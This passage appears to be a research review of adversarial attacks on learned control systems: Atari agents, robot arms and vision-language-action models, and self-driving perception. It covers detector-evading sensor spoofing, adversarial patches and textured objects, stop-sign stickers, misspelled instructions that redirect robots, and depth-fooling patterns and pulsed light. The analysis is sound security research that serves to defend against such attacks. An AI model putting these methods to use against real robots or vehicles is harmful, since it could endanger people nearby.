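An attacker who wants to avoid notice may alter only a few frames. This can work in Pong because a wrong move loses the point when the ball is about to reach the paddle but does no harm when the ball is far away. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) used the policy's action probabilities to find these critical moments. At each step they subtracted the probability of the least likely action from that of the most likely one, and attacked only if the difference exceeded a threshold. In five Atari games, this did as much damage as attacking every frame while altering only about a quarter of them. The method requires a good policy, since a large difference marks a critical moment only if the policy has learned when the choice of action matters. Kos and Song got a similar result by attacking when the policy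 predicted a high reward.

An attack on a robot arm may work best near the start of a movement. *ANNIE* (2025) describes an attack on robot policies that perturbs frames more often early in a movement, to set the movement's direction, and less often afterwards. This fits the results of Wu and colleagues, since an arm that has moved to the wrong place may fail even after its camera images are no longer perturbed.

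### Steering towards a chosen goal

Other attacks aim for a particular outcome. Lin and colleagues tried to bring a game-playing agent to a state of their choice in four steps:

1. Train a model that predicts future frames from the current frame and a sequence of actions.
2. Sample 2,000 action sequences, keep the 400 that end closest to the target, and repeat the search around those.
3. Perturb the current frame so that the policy takes the first action of the best sequence.
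4. Observe the real next frame and plan again from there.

In three of the five games, the attack brought the agent to the target within 40 steps more than 70 percent of the time. Because the attacker plans again after every step, it can correct for earlier failures, just as closed-loop control lets a policy correct its own mistakes.

Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, gave the agent a new objective instead of a target state. They placed a second network in front of a trained Pong policy to add a small perturbation to each input. They trained only this added network, with a reward for hitting the middle fifth of the opponent's line, and the unchanged Pong policy began to pursue the attacker's objective. They needed the policy's gradients during training, the same game to train in, and control over the policy's input stream. They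 describe the perturbations as "quasi-perceptible", so some viewers might notice them.

Qiaoben and colleagues combine this idea with the search for the worst outcome. They first train a separate policy to earn as little reward as possible, then perturb the victim's observations so that the victim imitates that policy. They report that this lowered the victim's scores more than earlier attacks did in most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks they tried.

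### Can an attacker avoid the fault detector?

Vehicles and industrial machines often have a fault detector, which compares sensor readings with the predictions of a model of the machine and raises an alarm if they differ too much. An attack designed to cause as much disruption as possible may set off this alarm. *Resiliency of Perception-Based Controllers Against Attacks* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) cites an example in which one research group misled an end-to-end driving policy with black lines painted on the road. Another group's detector easily caught the attack.

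In *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022), a longer version of the work, Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic asked when an attacker could get past every possible detector. They call an attack *strictly stealthy* if no detector raises alarms more often during the attack than in normal operation. An attack is ε-stealthy if no detector's probability of raising an alarm increases by more than ε during the attack, so ε here is not a perturbation budget.

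Their attack begins with a tiny false offset s. At every step, the attacker replaces the camera image and the other sensor readings with those the car would produce if it were displaced by s from its true position. The controller steers this apparent position to the lane centre, which leaves the real car at a distance s from the centre. The attacker lets s grow exactly as a small error would grow in a car that nobody was steering. The detector therefore receives readings that resemble those of a normal car recovering from a tiny disturbance.

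The attack works under two main conditions, along with some technical limits on how sharply the system's behaviour can change:

- *Errors grow without control.* A car pointing slightly to the left drifts further left until someone steers. If errors died out by themselves, so would the false offset.
- *The controller reliably removes errors.* The attack leaves one trace, the initial disturbance, and the controller erases it. A controller that corrects errors faster can therefore be easier to deceive.

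Khazraei and colleagues simulated a car travelling at 25 metres a second, steered by a policy that used camera images and a heading sensor. They started with false offsets of 1 mm in position and 0.001 radians in heading. At that speed, the heading error moves the car sideways by 2.5 cm a second, or about 75 cm in half a minute. The car drifted to the left or right side of the road, depending on the sign of the offset. Over 1,000 runs, two standard detectors raised alarms at no more than their normal false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

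This attacker is much more powerful than one with a sticker. The theory assumes that the attacker fully knows the vehicle's dynamics and can falsify images and other sensor readings together, which Khazraei and colleagues expect to require access to the vehicle's software or data links. It also sets no limit on how much the image may change. In the driving simulation, they shifted the whole picture sideways, which produced a plausible view of the road from the wrong position. A person steering by that picture would also have drifted off course, so the result is more about sensor security than about any flaw in what the policy learned.

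The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system that doesn't meet them may still be unsafe. Khazraei and colleagues suggest that a machine whose errors die out without control would be protected, but they leave the proof to future work. Less accurate perception could also weaken the attacker's guarantee of staying hidden, but it would make steering worse on every ordinary trip.

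## How badly do attacks affect today's robot policies?

In most published tests on robot arms, an attacker who has the policy's parameters can make the arm fail most of its attempts at a task. Policies that normally complete 60 to 100 percent of their tasks often complete less than a third under attack, and some complete none. Attacks computed on a different model have much less consistent effects. There is little evidence that an attacker who changes only the image can make an arm perform a specific harmful action.

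Nearly all the policies in these tests learned by *behaviour cloning*, which means copying recorded demonstrations. Many of the tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Its four groups of ten tasks test spatial relations, object recognition, goals and long sequences.

The headline drops in these studies are in percentage points, although several of the studies write them as percentages. If success falls from 80 to 40 percent, for example, the drop is 40 percentage points, which is half of the original rate.

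### Every pixel of the camera feed

Digital attacks on the whole image give the attacker the most control. In *How vulnerable is my policy?*, Patil, Kalra and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated attacker this control and access to the parameters of five kinds of behaviour-cloning policy, including Diffusion Policy, which starts from random actions and refines them in steps. The attacker altered each image in repeated gradient steps to push the policy's output away from its normal action.

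Average success fell from 99 to 20 percent on an easy task, lifting a cube. On a harder task, pushing a T-shaped block into position, the average score fell from 0.74 to 0.16. Patil and colleagues also computed a single perturbation in advance and added it to every image. On the lifting task, this reduced the success rate of four of the five policies to zero, while random noise left all five with success rates of at least 80 percent.

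The fixed perturbation affected Diffusion Policy less when the policy carried out more actions per image. Patil and colleagues suggest this is because the perturbation had fewer chances to influence it. However, a robot that acts for longer on one image also takes longer to correct a mistake.

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Learned Policies for Surgical Robotic Tasks*, ran similar attacks on a real surgical robot, the research version of the da Vinci system. Working on soft artificial tissue, the robot removed a piece of foam that represented dead tissue in one task and pushed a needle into a raised wound in the other. The team trained three policies for each task: Diffusion Policy, π0 ("pi-zero", a vision-language-action model) and ACT, which outputs short sequences of actions. The attacker had access to the policies' parameters and could change the camera image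 but not the robot's readings of its own joints.

They compared three ways to compute the perturbation:

- one fixed perturbation, computed in advance from the training images;
- a new perturbation for each image, computed by gradient steps while the robot worked;
- a second network, trained in advance, that produced changes resembling a shift in lighting or contrast.

Without an attack, the policies completed 72 percent of trials on average, and random noise reduced this only to 67 percent. Across all the attacks, the average was 11 percent. Jin and colleagues report this as a "61% reduction", which is a drop of 61 percentage points, or about 85 percent of the original rate. When the aim was only to disrupt the task, every policy failed all ten trials under the second and third methods. But with only ten trials, a policy with a true success rate of 26 percent would still fail every one about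 once in twenty times.

The most effective methods also have practical drawbacks. Computing a perturbation for each image took about a tenth of a second for ACT but three to five seconds for the other two policies, which is too slow for a robot that keeps moving. The trained network needed at most 20 milliseconds, but it often changed the images more. Structural similarity between the altered and original images was as low as 0.68, where 1 means identical. Jin and colleagues used such scores to measure visibility and did not report whether surgeons would notice the changes. Surgeons control today's da Vinci systems themselves, so the experiment concerns a possible future product.

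### A patch in the camera's view

Most experiments with adversarial patches paste the pattern into the image digitally instead of printing it. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) designed a patch for an attacker who has the model's image and text encoders but doesn't know how the rest of the model chooses actions. They optimised the patch to move the encoded image as far as possible from its normal values and to disrupt its match with the encoded instruction.

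The patch covered about 5 percent of the image. On LIBERO, it reduced the success rate of OpenVLA, a widely used open-source model, from 75 percent to zero. A patch of random noise reduced it to 53 percent, so about 21 of the 75 points may come from having any unfamiliar patch in the image. The two other models did better. The adversarial patch reduced OpenVLA-OFT from 97 to 35 percent and π0 from 85 to 54 percent, while random patches reduced them to 86 and 81 percent.

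Both of these models use a second camera on the robot's wrist, and Xu and colleagues suggest the extra view may help. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the camera. The experiment also favoured the attacker by putting a separate patch in each camera's image, whereas a single printed patch would have to work from both angles.

Attackers can also combine a patch with a changed instruction. In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked one OpenVLA model on LIBERO by changing its images, its instructions, or both. Changing only the instructions caused average failure rates of 40 to 82 percent. Changing both, so that the model no longer matched words to the right parts of the scene, caused failure rates of 96 to 100 percent. But a patch on the robot's arm alone caused 100 percent failure, so these results can't show that combining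 the two adds much.

Yan and colleagues ran only five trials per task and did not report a failure rate without an attack. In Xu and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA failed about 25 percent of LIBERO tasks without an attack. Scattering black and white pixels over the image, with no optimisation, caused 85 percent failure in Yan and colleagues' tests. Many of the failures they counted may therefore not have depended on an optimised perturbation. A high failure rate is weak evidence of an adversarial weakness unless the experiment compares the attack with a random disturbance of similar strength.

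Many patch attacks assume the attacker has images of the whole task before designing the patch. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker to the first 10 to 40 frames. The attack places the patch in the region the model weights most heavily when it processes the instruction. It then optimises the pattern to shift that weight away from the objects named in the instruction and to bend the arm's path sharply. The attacker still needs internal information from the model.

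When computed from the first 30 frames of a run, the patch caused OpenVLA to fail 81 percent of LIBERO attempts on average, compared with 55 to 59 percent for three earlier attacks under the same restriction. With only ten frames, the patch caused it to fail 59 percent. Computing a patch took about 50 seconds on a powerful processor, so an attacker would probably have to observe one run and use the patch on a later one.

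Wang and colleagues then printed a patch 18 centimetres square and mounted it in the workspace of a real arm controlled by OpenVLA. In 50 trials per condition, success at putting a bottle into a pot fell from 72 to 12 percent, and success at moving a toy tiger between bowls fell from 58 to 8 percent. This is good evidence that a patch can still work when it is printed and seen through a real camera, though the fixed overhead camera facing the patch made conditions favourable to the attack. Wang and colleagues report no hardware trials with an ordinary printed picture, which might also have caused some failures. However, the random patches in Xu and colleagues' simulations did much less damage than these drops of 50 to 60 points.

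### An object in the scene

A ball looks similar from every side, unlike a flat patch, which loses its effect if it turns away from the camera. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put an adversarial texture on a ball with a radius of 3 centimetres and placed it at random positions in a two-armed robot's workspace. They attacked π0 and RDT, another vision-language-action model, on 13 simulated tasks such as opening a laptop or shaking a bottle.

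The attack was black-box, meaning it did not use the models' parameters, but it required a simulator and many runs of the target model. At each step, it ran the robot with two slightly different textures, compared the results and adjusted the texture in the more harmful direction. The measure of harm combined failed tasks, departures from the normal path and jerky motion. The search took about a week on one processor.

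Yang and colleagues report that the sphere reduced average success by 31.2 to 39.9 percent. These are percentage points, and the relative losses are larger:

| Model and setting | Success without sphere | Success with sphere | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT, tidy table | 60% | 27% | 32.3 | 54% |
| RDT, varied scene | 33% | 2% | 31.2 | 94% |
| π0, tidy table | 77% | 37% | 39.9 | 52% |
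| π0, varied scene | 36% | 2% | 33.8 | 95% |

The success rates in the table are averages of the 13 individual task results, and they differ by up to 2.4 points from the averages Yang and colleagues report.

The range of 31.2 to 39.9 applies only to simulation. On a real two-armed robot, tested on five of the tasks, RDT's success rate fell from 43 to 18 percent and π0's from 60 to 28 percent, drops of 25.6 and 31.8 points. Yang and colleagues also give figures of 81.4 and 82.2 percent for the hardware tests, but these are the share of the simulated effect that remained on the real robot, not the loss of success. The team does not state how many hardware trials it ran.

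They also report no test with a plain sphere, which might distract a policy too. When they optimised the texture only for jerky motion, the sphere reduced success by 8 to 12 points. A plain sphere would probably do no more harm, which suggests that most of the drop comes from the texture. The models were fragile even without an attacker. The varied scene, with random lighting, materials and clutter, lowered success by 26 points for RDT and 41 for π0 before the sphere was added, about as much as the sphere lowered it on a tidy table.

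The sphere's effect also depended on how many camera views it appeared in. When it appeared in only one of the three, success fell by 14 to 19 points.

### A model the attacker can't examine

An attacker targeting a private policy may have to rely on transfer. Perturbations of every pixel transferred unevenly in Patil and colleagues' tests. In the block-pushing task, they seriously impaired most of the other policies, but Diffusion Policy scored 0.61 to 0.80, compared with 0.82 under random noise. In the lifting task, Diffusion Policy still succeeded every time. On the surgical robot, the fixed perturbation computed on ACT transferred poorly to π0. The network that imitated lighting changes disrupted π0 on the same task, but it had limited success when Jin and colleagues trained it on a different task.

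Patches optimised only to cause errors in vision-language-action models often look like part of a robot arm, and this resemblance might help them transfer. Xu and colleagues suggest that the image encoders have overfitted to robot arms, which appear in almost every training picture. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by pasting an ordinary picture of an arm into the camera image. One OpenVLA model's failure rate rose from 16 to 66 percent.

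Fu and colleagues then optimised a patch to exploit this by suppressing the model's internal representation of the real arm and making the representation of the patch resemble an arm. If the model mistakes the patch for its arm, it will plan movements from the wrong starting position. They computed the patch on one OpenVLA model and tested it on 11 others in LIBERO. The average failure rate was 61.6 percent, compared with 12.7 percent without a patch and 37.5 percent for the best earlier attack.

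That average combines very different results:

| Models under attack | Failure without patch | Failure with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Three other versions of OpenVLA | 17–45% | 99.6–100% |
| Four versions of UniVLA | 2–7% | 25–100% |
| Four versions of CronusVLA | 4–14% | 12–28% |

The other OpenVLA models share their design with the one Fu and colleagues used to compute the patch, so they are a weak test of transfer. The average failure rate without them is 47 percent. CronusVLA, which uses several frames to choose an action, mostly kept working. It may be harder to mislead about the position of its arm, but the experiment doesn't establish why it did better.

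A patch computed from photographs of real robots worked about as well in the simulator, with an average failure rate of 63.7 percent over all 12 models. This shows that the effect does not depend on the simulator's graphics, but Fu and colleagues did not run the attack on a physical robot. Their results make it hard to predict whether a patch would cause an unfamiliar private model to fail on almost every attempt or on very few.

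### How much the studies establish together

The table lists the main image-based studies, ordered roughly by how much of the image the attacker must control, with the transfer attack last. Success rates are averages over the tasks unless the table lists a rate for each task.

| Study | Policies and tasks | Attacker's control and access | Success without attack → with attack | Real robot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
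| Patil and colleagues | Five behaviour-cloning policies; lifting a cube, pushing a block | Every pixel; parameters | Lifting: 99% → 20%. Pushing (score): 0.74 → 0.16 | No |
| Jin and colleagues | ACT, Diffusion Policy, π0; two surgical tasks | Every pixel; parameters | 72% → 11% | Yes, 10 trials per setting |
| Xu and colleagues | OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0; LIBERO | Patch in each camera image; encoder parameters | 75% → 0%; 97% → 35%; 85% → 54% | No |
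| Yan and colleagues | OpenVLA; LIBERO | Patch on the arm; parameters | Not given → 0% | No |
| Wang and colleagues | OpenVLA; two real tasks, plus LIBERO | One printed patch; early frames and partial model access | 72% → 12%; 58% → 8% | Yes, 50 trials per condition |
| Yang and colleagues | RDT, π0; five real tasks, plus 13 simulated | One sphere; model outputs only | RDT: 43% → 18%. π0: 60% → 28% | Yes, number of trials not given |
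| Fu and colleagues | 11 models of three types; LIBERO | Patch; parameters of a different model | 87% → 38% | No |

These seven studies are not fully independent, because four of them use LIBERO and attack OpenVLA, which has been the weakest model in several comparisons. The vision-language-action models are public, and most date from 2024 or 2025. None of the studies attacked a commercial robot or a company's private policy, so the evidence about such systems is indirect.

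The policies tested on hardware also had low success rates before they were attacked, between 43 and 72 percent on average. A policy that often fails without an attack may have little margin for error, so a product good enough to sell might resist attacks better. But reliability alone does not seem to be enough protection. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on simulated tasks fell from 97 to 35 percent when Xu and colleagues added their patch.

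Failure in these tests usually means the robot did not complete the task within the allowed number of steps. A robot that stops moving counts the same as one that swings its arm into a shelf. The results are therefore much better evidence of whether an attacker can stop a robot from working than of how dangerous the robot becomes.

### Can an attacker choose what the robot does?

An attacker who wants to hurt someone may not need precise control. When the policies on the surgical robot failed, the gripper sometimes moved far past its target, and needles could snap. In a patient, such errors might cause injury even if the attacker did not choose the movement. For a robot that sorts groceries, most failures would be harmless, and a dangerous outcome would usually require the attacker to steer the arm.

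The evidence that image perturbations can steer a robot is weak. Jin and colleagues tried to push one of the surgical robot's wrist joints in a chosen direction. Their most effective method shifted the joint's action by 1.9 to 4.6 percent of its normal size in the foam task and by 0.2 to 0.7 percent in the suturing task. The method that computed a new perturbation for each image sometimes shifted the joint the wrong way.

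Jin and colleagues argue that these small shifts added up as the robot moved, and illustrate this with one run of each task. The steering attacks caused most attempts to fail, but they do not count how many runs ended where the attacker wanted. Patil and colleagues also aimed some attacks at chosen actions, but their main results measure whether the task failed.

Attacks that alter the instruction have gone much further. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, changed the text so slightly that a person would still read it as the original command. In one example, "put the bowl on the stove" became "put the bowl on the staove", and the robot put the bowl on the plate. They counted an attack as successful only if the robot failed the original task and completed the attacker's.

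By this strict measure, the attack succeeded in 83 to 98 percent of eligible episodes on nine models, changing an average of 3.4 characters. The attacker had to try many candidates on the same model in the same scene to find each wording. Small changes also made a real six-jointed arm's success rate on the original tasks collapse.

Episodes were eligible only if the robot could complete both the original task and the attacker's task when asked plainly. The attack therefore only had to trigger a task the robot already knew how to do, which is probably easier than forcing an unfamiliar movement. This can still be dangerous. For example, a kitchen robot that can put a plastic bowl on either a plate or a stove could start a fire if an attack made it choose the stove while it was hot.

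Puthumanaillam and colleagues did not change the camera image, so their results do not show that a patch or faint noise could redirect a robot in the same way. Such an attack is plausible because these models combine the picture and the instruction before choosing an action, and written signs in the camera's view could also introduce misleading text. In the 2017 and 2018 experiments on game-playing agents, image perturbations produced outcomes the attacker had chosen. The image-based studies of robot arms covered here show that attackers can often make a task fail, but they give no comparable count of attacks that produced a chosen physical outcome.

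## Do physical attacks on driving systems cause dangerous driving?

Physical attacks have made simulated cars run stop signs and hit pedestrians, and a projected pattern has triggered emergency braking in a real driving test. There is much less evidence that physical attacks make commercial cars drive dangerously. An attack that hides a sign in most camera frames often has no effect, because the car can register the sign from the few frames where it is still detectable. An attack that adds something false to the scene may need to work for only half a second.

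### The stop-sign dispute of 2017 and 2018

Much of the early research concerned stop signs, which an attacker can alter without touching the car. Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017) that such attacks might have little practical effect. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper, photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres to imitate a full-size sign several metres from a car, and ran YOLO, a widely used object detector, on the photographs.

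From 0.5 metres, YOLO found 65 percent of the unaltered signs but only 29 percent of those altered with the most effective method. From 1.5 metres, the rates were 28 and 27 percent, so the alteration made almost no difference. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car approaching an altered sign would read it correctly in most frames and usually act correctly. But some coarser patterns, computed against a sign classifier, did more harm from 1.5 metres than from 0.5.

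Later that month, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) published *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, which describes a single pattern designed to work at many distances. They optimised it over many views of a stop sign, including real photographs taken from different distances and angles, and versions with altered brightness. They confined the pattern to a few black and white stickers that resembled graffiti, and favoured colours that a printer could reproduce.

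"Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" reports a drive-by test of a stop sign altered with black and white stickers. The researchers filmed the sign with a phone on a car moving at up to 20 mph, starting about 250 feet away. They checked every tenth frame, and their classifier labelled the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in 84.8 percent of those frames. It made the same error in every frame they checked of a full-size poster that looked like a faded stop sign.

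The 84.8 percent figure is weaker evidence about cars than it may seem. Eykholt and colleagues built the classifier themselves, had full access to it, and cropped each frame to the sign by hand. A car's software has to find the sign before it can classify it. When they cropped the images more loosely, the classifier gave their chosen label 70 percent of the time on average.

The Illinois team replied in October with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017). They ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the sticker team's own videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues suggested that tight cropping had removed much of the variation in size and angle that would disrupt the pattern. But the stickers had been optimised against classifiers, so the experiment tested whether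 the attack transferred to detectors, and Lu and colleagues did not claim that detectors were immune.

By December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, three of the four researchers who wrote the reply, had fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including with physical objects. Their paper, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, reports that this took large perturbations. Most of the sticker team then adapted their method to detectors in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). Outdoors, YOLO missed the sign in 72.5 percent of frames with a poster and 63.5 percent with stickers. The same poster fooled Faster R-CNN in 40.2 percent of outdoor frames, although the team had not computed it for that detector.

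These experiments showed that a printed pattern could fool a detector, but none of them included the rest of a driving system, so they didn't show whether a car would drive past the sign.

### Why the simulated car still stopped

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested published stop-sign attacks in a complete modular pipeline with a detector, tracker, planner and controller. They printed full-size altered signs, filmed them from the road at distances of 45 to 4 metres, and measured how often four detectors missed the sign in each distance range. They then drove a simulated car with this pipeline towards a stop sign and deleted the sign from the detector's output at those rates.

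The study tested five combinations of attack and detector, in which the detector missed the stop sign in an average of 71.2, 53.3, 53.1, 41.0 and 5.2 percent of frames. Yet at 25, 30 and 35 mph, none of the attacks made the car cross the stop line in cases where it could reliably stop for an unaltered sign. Each result came from ten runs.

The main reason was the tracker, which keeps an object on the car's list through short gaps in detection. With the settings in Baidu's Apollo driving software, for example, a tracker adds an object after four consecutive detections and removes it after six consecutive misses. At 30 mph, the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop. One attack reduced a detector's success from 80 to 38 percent at 20 to 25 metres, but the detector still found the sign in 90.4 percent of frames between 15 and 20 metres. If misses are independent across frames, the chance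 of missing the sign in any given six frames is less than one in a million. The car therefore had the sign on its list before it needed to brake.

The component-level figures also make the attacks look stronger than they were. The 71.2 percent average covers nine distance ranges, and that detector, an older version of YOLO, could not detect even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged the same way, its miss rate for the unaltered sign is 66.4 percent, so the stickers added only about five percentage points. An attack raised the miss rate of a newer version, YOLO v5, from 26.0 to 41.0 percent.

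### An attack designed around the braking point

Earlier attackers optimised their patterns evenly over a wide range of sign sizes. Wang, Luo and colleagues made two changes to match what happens as a car approaches a sign.

The first was to give each size of the sign in the image a realistic weight. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = Lf/D wide in the image, where f is the camera's focal length. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign appears at a given size is proportional to 1/s². The car therefore records many more frames in which the sign is far away and looks small than frames in which it is close and looks large.

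The second was to concentrate the new patterns on distances where the attack could affect the outcome. Once the car is within its braking distance, it can't stop before the line even if it detects the sign, and from too far away the detector can't find the sign anyway.

The table shows how often the car then crossed the stop line. The original patterns had caused no violations in these six cases. A dash marks a speed the researchers excluded because the car did not always stop for an unaltered sign.

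| Pattern and detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 stickers, YOLO v2 | 100% | – | – |
| 2022 pattern, YOLO v3 | 40% | 100% | – |
| 2022 pattern, YOLO v5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The average is about 72 percent, which Wang, Luo and colleagues describe as an increase of around 70 percent. Weighting the sizes alone produced violations in 20 percent of runs on average, and restricting the distances alone produced them in 28 percent.

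The attack worked better at higher speeds because a faster car has to start braking further from the sign, so the pattern only has to hide the sign while it is small in the image. At 25 mph, the pattern has to keep the sign hidden until the car is about 10 metres away. The redesigned pattern for YOLO v5 hid the sign in only 4 percent of frames between 10 and 15 metres, and the car always stopped. The 10 percent figure in the table comes from a further modified pattern.

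The original patterns caused no violations at 35 mph, but that result depended on the car braking hard, at 6 metres per second squared. With braking limited to 3.4 metres per second squared, the car committed violations in 20 percent of runs with the 2022 pattern under one tracker setting and 50 percent under another. The gentler stop takes about 36 metres instead of 20. At that distance YOLO v5 often missed an unaltered sign too, so the car might have failed some of these runs without an attack.

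Hiding pedestrians was also easier than hiding signs. In the same simulator, an existing adversarial T-shirt pattern led to collisions in about 47 percent of runs, and the redesigned version in 82 percent. The researchers give no collision rate for a pedestrian in an ordinary T-shirt, so it's unclear how many of these collisions the patterns caused.

These experiments show that a physical pattern can cause dangerous driving, at least when the attacker knows the detector and the car relies on it alone. It is less certain how often this would happen on a road. The simulation deleted detections independently from frame to frame, whereas real misses probably occur in runs, which would help an attack outlast the tracker. But many cars have additional sensors, and an attacker usually can't examine a carmaker's detector.

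### Tests on four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested attacks in which the attacker does not know the detector. They borrowed or rented four recent cars that display road signs to the driver. They agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they tested from a list of five: a Tesla Model 3, a Toyota Camry, a Nissan Sentra, a Mazda CX-30 and a Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both.

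The team recreated three published attacks that had transferred between detectors in earlier physical tests. They used two public detectors to compute the patterns for each attack, stuck the patterns onto stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs, and drove each car past them on the roof of a parking structure. They tested 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign, running each three times.

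In 28 combinations, the car displayed the correct sign every time. In the other two, which involved the same car, the attack prevented it from displaying the stop sign in all three runs. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers' transfer tests. The two figures measure different things because the original papers mostly counted misread frames, while the new tests counted whole approaches to a sign.

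Results in the original papers poorly predicted results on the cars. The attack with the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8 percent, failed against all four cars, even though its designers reported fooling an unnamed commercial car. The 2018 sticker method had the lowest reported rate, 18.9 percent, but one of its patterns worked every time on the vulnerable car. An attacker who could try several patterns on the same model of car might find one that works reliably.

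The 28 failures are reasonable evidence that these patterns do not work on most cars. They are weaker evidence about any single combination, because an attack that works 40 percent of the time would still fail three runs in a row about one time in five.

The tests also did not measure dangerous driving. The team drove at 5 mph for safety and counted an attack as successful if the dashboard did not show the sign when it should have. A missing symbol may not matter to a driver who can see the sign. If the dashboard showed a stop sign just before the car passed it, the attack counted as a failure, although at normal speed that would be too late for the car to stop.

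### How sign memory changes the odds

Three of the four cars kept signs in memory much longer than an ordinary tracker, which typically drops an object within three seconds. The researchers parked each car, held up a sign for one or three seconds and removed it. They waited up to a minute, then drove on. The three cars still treated the sign as present until they passed its position.

This kind of memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a car has m separate opportunities to detect and store a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability x. An attack that hides a sign has to succeed every time, which has probability xᵐ, while an attack that fakes one has to succeed only once, which has probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

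At 30 mph, a car covers the last 30 metres before a sign in about 2.2 seconds. If it needs 0.22 seconds to detect and store a sign, it has ten chances to do so in that distance.

| Success at each moment | Hiding a sign through all ten | Faking a sign at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% |

An attack with a 90 percent chance of hiding a sign at each moment therefore usually fails, but a 10 percent chance of faking a sign at each moment is usually enough for an attack to succeed.

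The table assumes that the moments are independent. If success depended entirely on the light that day, the attack would succeed at all ten moments or fail at all ten, and the overall rates would stay at 90 and 10 percent. Real attacks probably fall between these extremes.

Success also varies with distance, and a hiding attack can fail because it is weak at a single range. The 2018 stickers hid the sign from YOLO v2 in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10 percent of frames at 5 to 10 metres. Their average success over the last 30 metres was 56.8 percent. After accounting for the driving system's memory, Wang, Xie and colleagues estimated that the stickers would hide the sign for the whole approach only 6.6 percent of the time.

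That estimate probably understates the danger, because it counts the attack as a failure if the car detects the sign at any point, even in the last few metres. A car that needs 15 metres to stop gains little from detecting a stop sign at 7 metres. The 2023 simulations used a better measure, which was whether the car crossed the line.

Memory also can't fully explain why most attacks on the commercial cars failed, because the only car without memory resisted every attack and the only car that was fooled had it. Differences between the private detectors and the public ones may have mattered more.

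Attacks that fake a sign deserve more attention than these tests gave them. For one published method, the researchers estimated that faking a stop sign would succeed 64.2 percent of the time on detectors the attacker had not used, compared with 12.4 percent for hiding one. They did not try fake signs on the four cars, so the 64.2 percent figure remains a prediction. A fake stop sign could cause needless braking, and a fake speed limit could encourage speeding, if the car or driver acted on it.

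### False distances and emergency braking

Two attacks published in September 2026 act earlier, interfering with how the image or distance estimate used by the driving software is produced.

A stereo camera estimates distance by finding the same point in images from two lenses and measuring the *disparity*, the number of pixels by which the point has shifted between them. Distance equals the focal length times the gap between the lenses, divided by the disparity. If the lenses are 12 centimetres apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 20 metres away has a disparity of 6 pixels. If stripes on the object repeat every 4 pixels, the software may match a stripe to its neighbour. The measured disparity is then 10 or 2 pixels, and the estimated distance is 12 or 60 metres.

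Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used repeating patterns to control errors in estimated distance. With one commercial stereo camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres further away or 12 metres closer than they were. They found a similar weakness in neural networks that estimate depth. Designing the patterns required no access to a network's parameters.

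In a real driving test, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). Simulations produced the effect at speeds of up to 40 km/h. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of the vehicle appear closer. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, warned that sudden braking could endanger vehicles behind, and that fences and other regular patterns can cause the same error without an attacker.

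This is stronger evidence of dangerous driving than a missing dashboard symbol, because the attack changed the driving software's commands to the vehicle. It is also consistent with the calculation for fake signs, since one brief false reading was enough. There is less direct evidence that an attack can cause a collision by delaying braking. Making an obstacle appear 20 metres further away could have this effect, but the researchers highlight unnecessary braking as the driving result.

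### Pulsed light

Many cameras use high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, which merges several exposures of different lengths to capture both bright and dark areas of a scene. This relies on the light staying roughly constant between exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) used a pulsing light to brighten some exposures more than others. Depending on the camera, the merged picture became too dark, too bright or low in contrast. The attacker needs a line of sight to the camera but no knowledge of its software.

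The clearest evidence that timing mattered came from a security camera. Pulsed light triggered its low-visibility response in all ten trials, whereas steady light and randomly timed flashes never did.

Domeke and colleagues also tested openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in a parked car with the light 3 metres in front of its camera. Without the pulsed light, openpilot displayed a red path to show that an object blocked the way, but with the light it displayed no path. The image of a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23 percent of frames.

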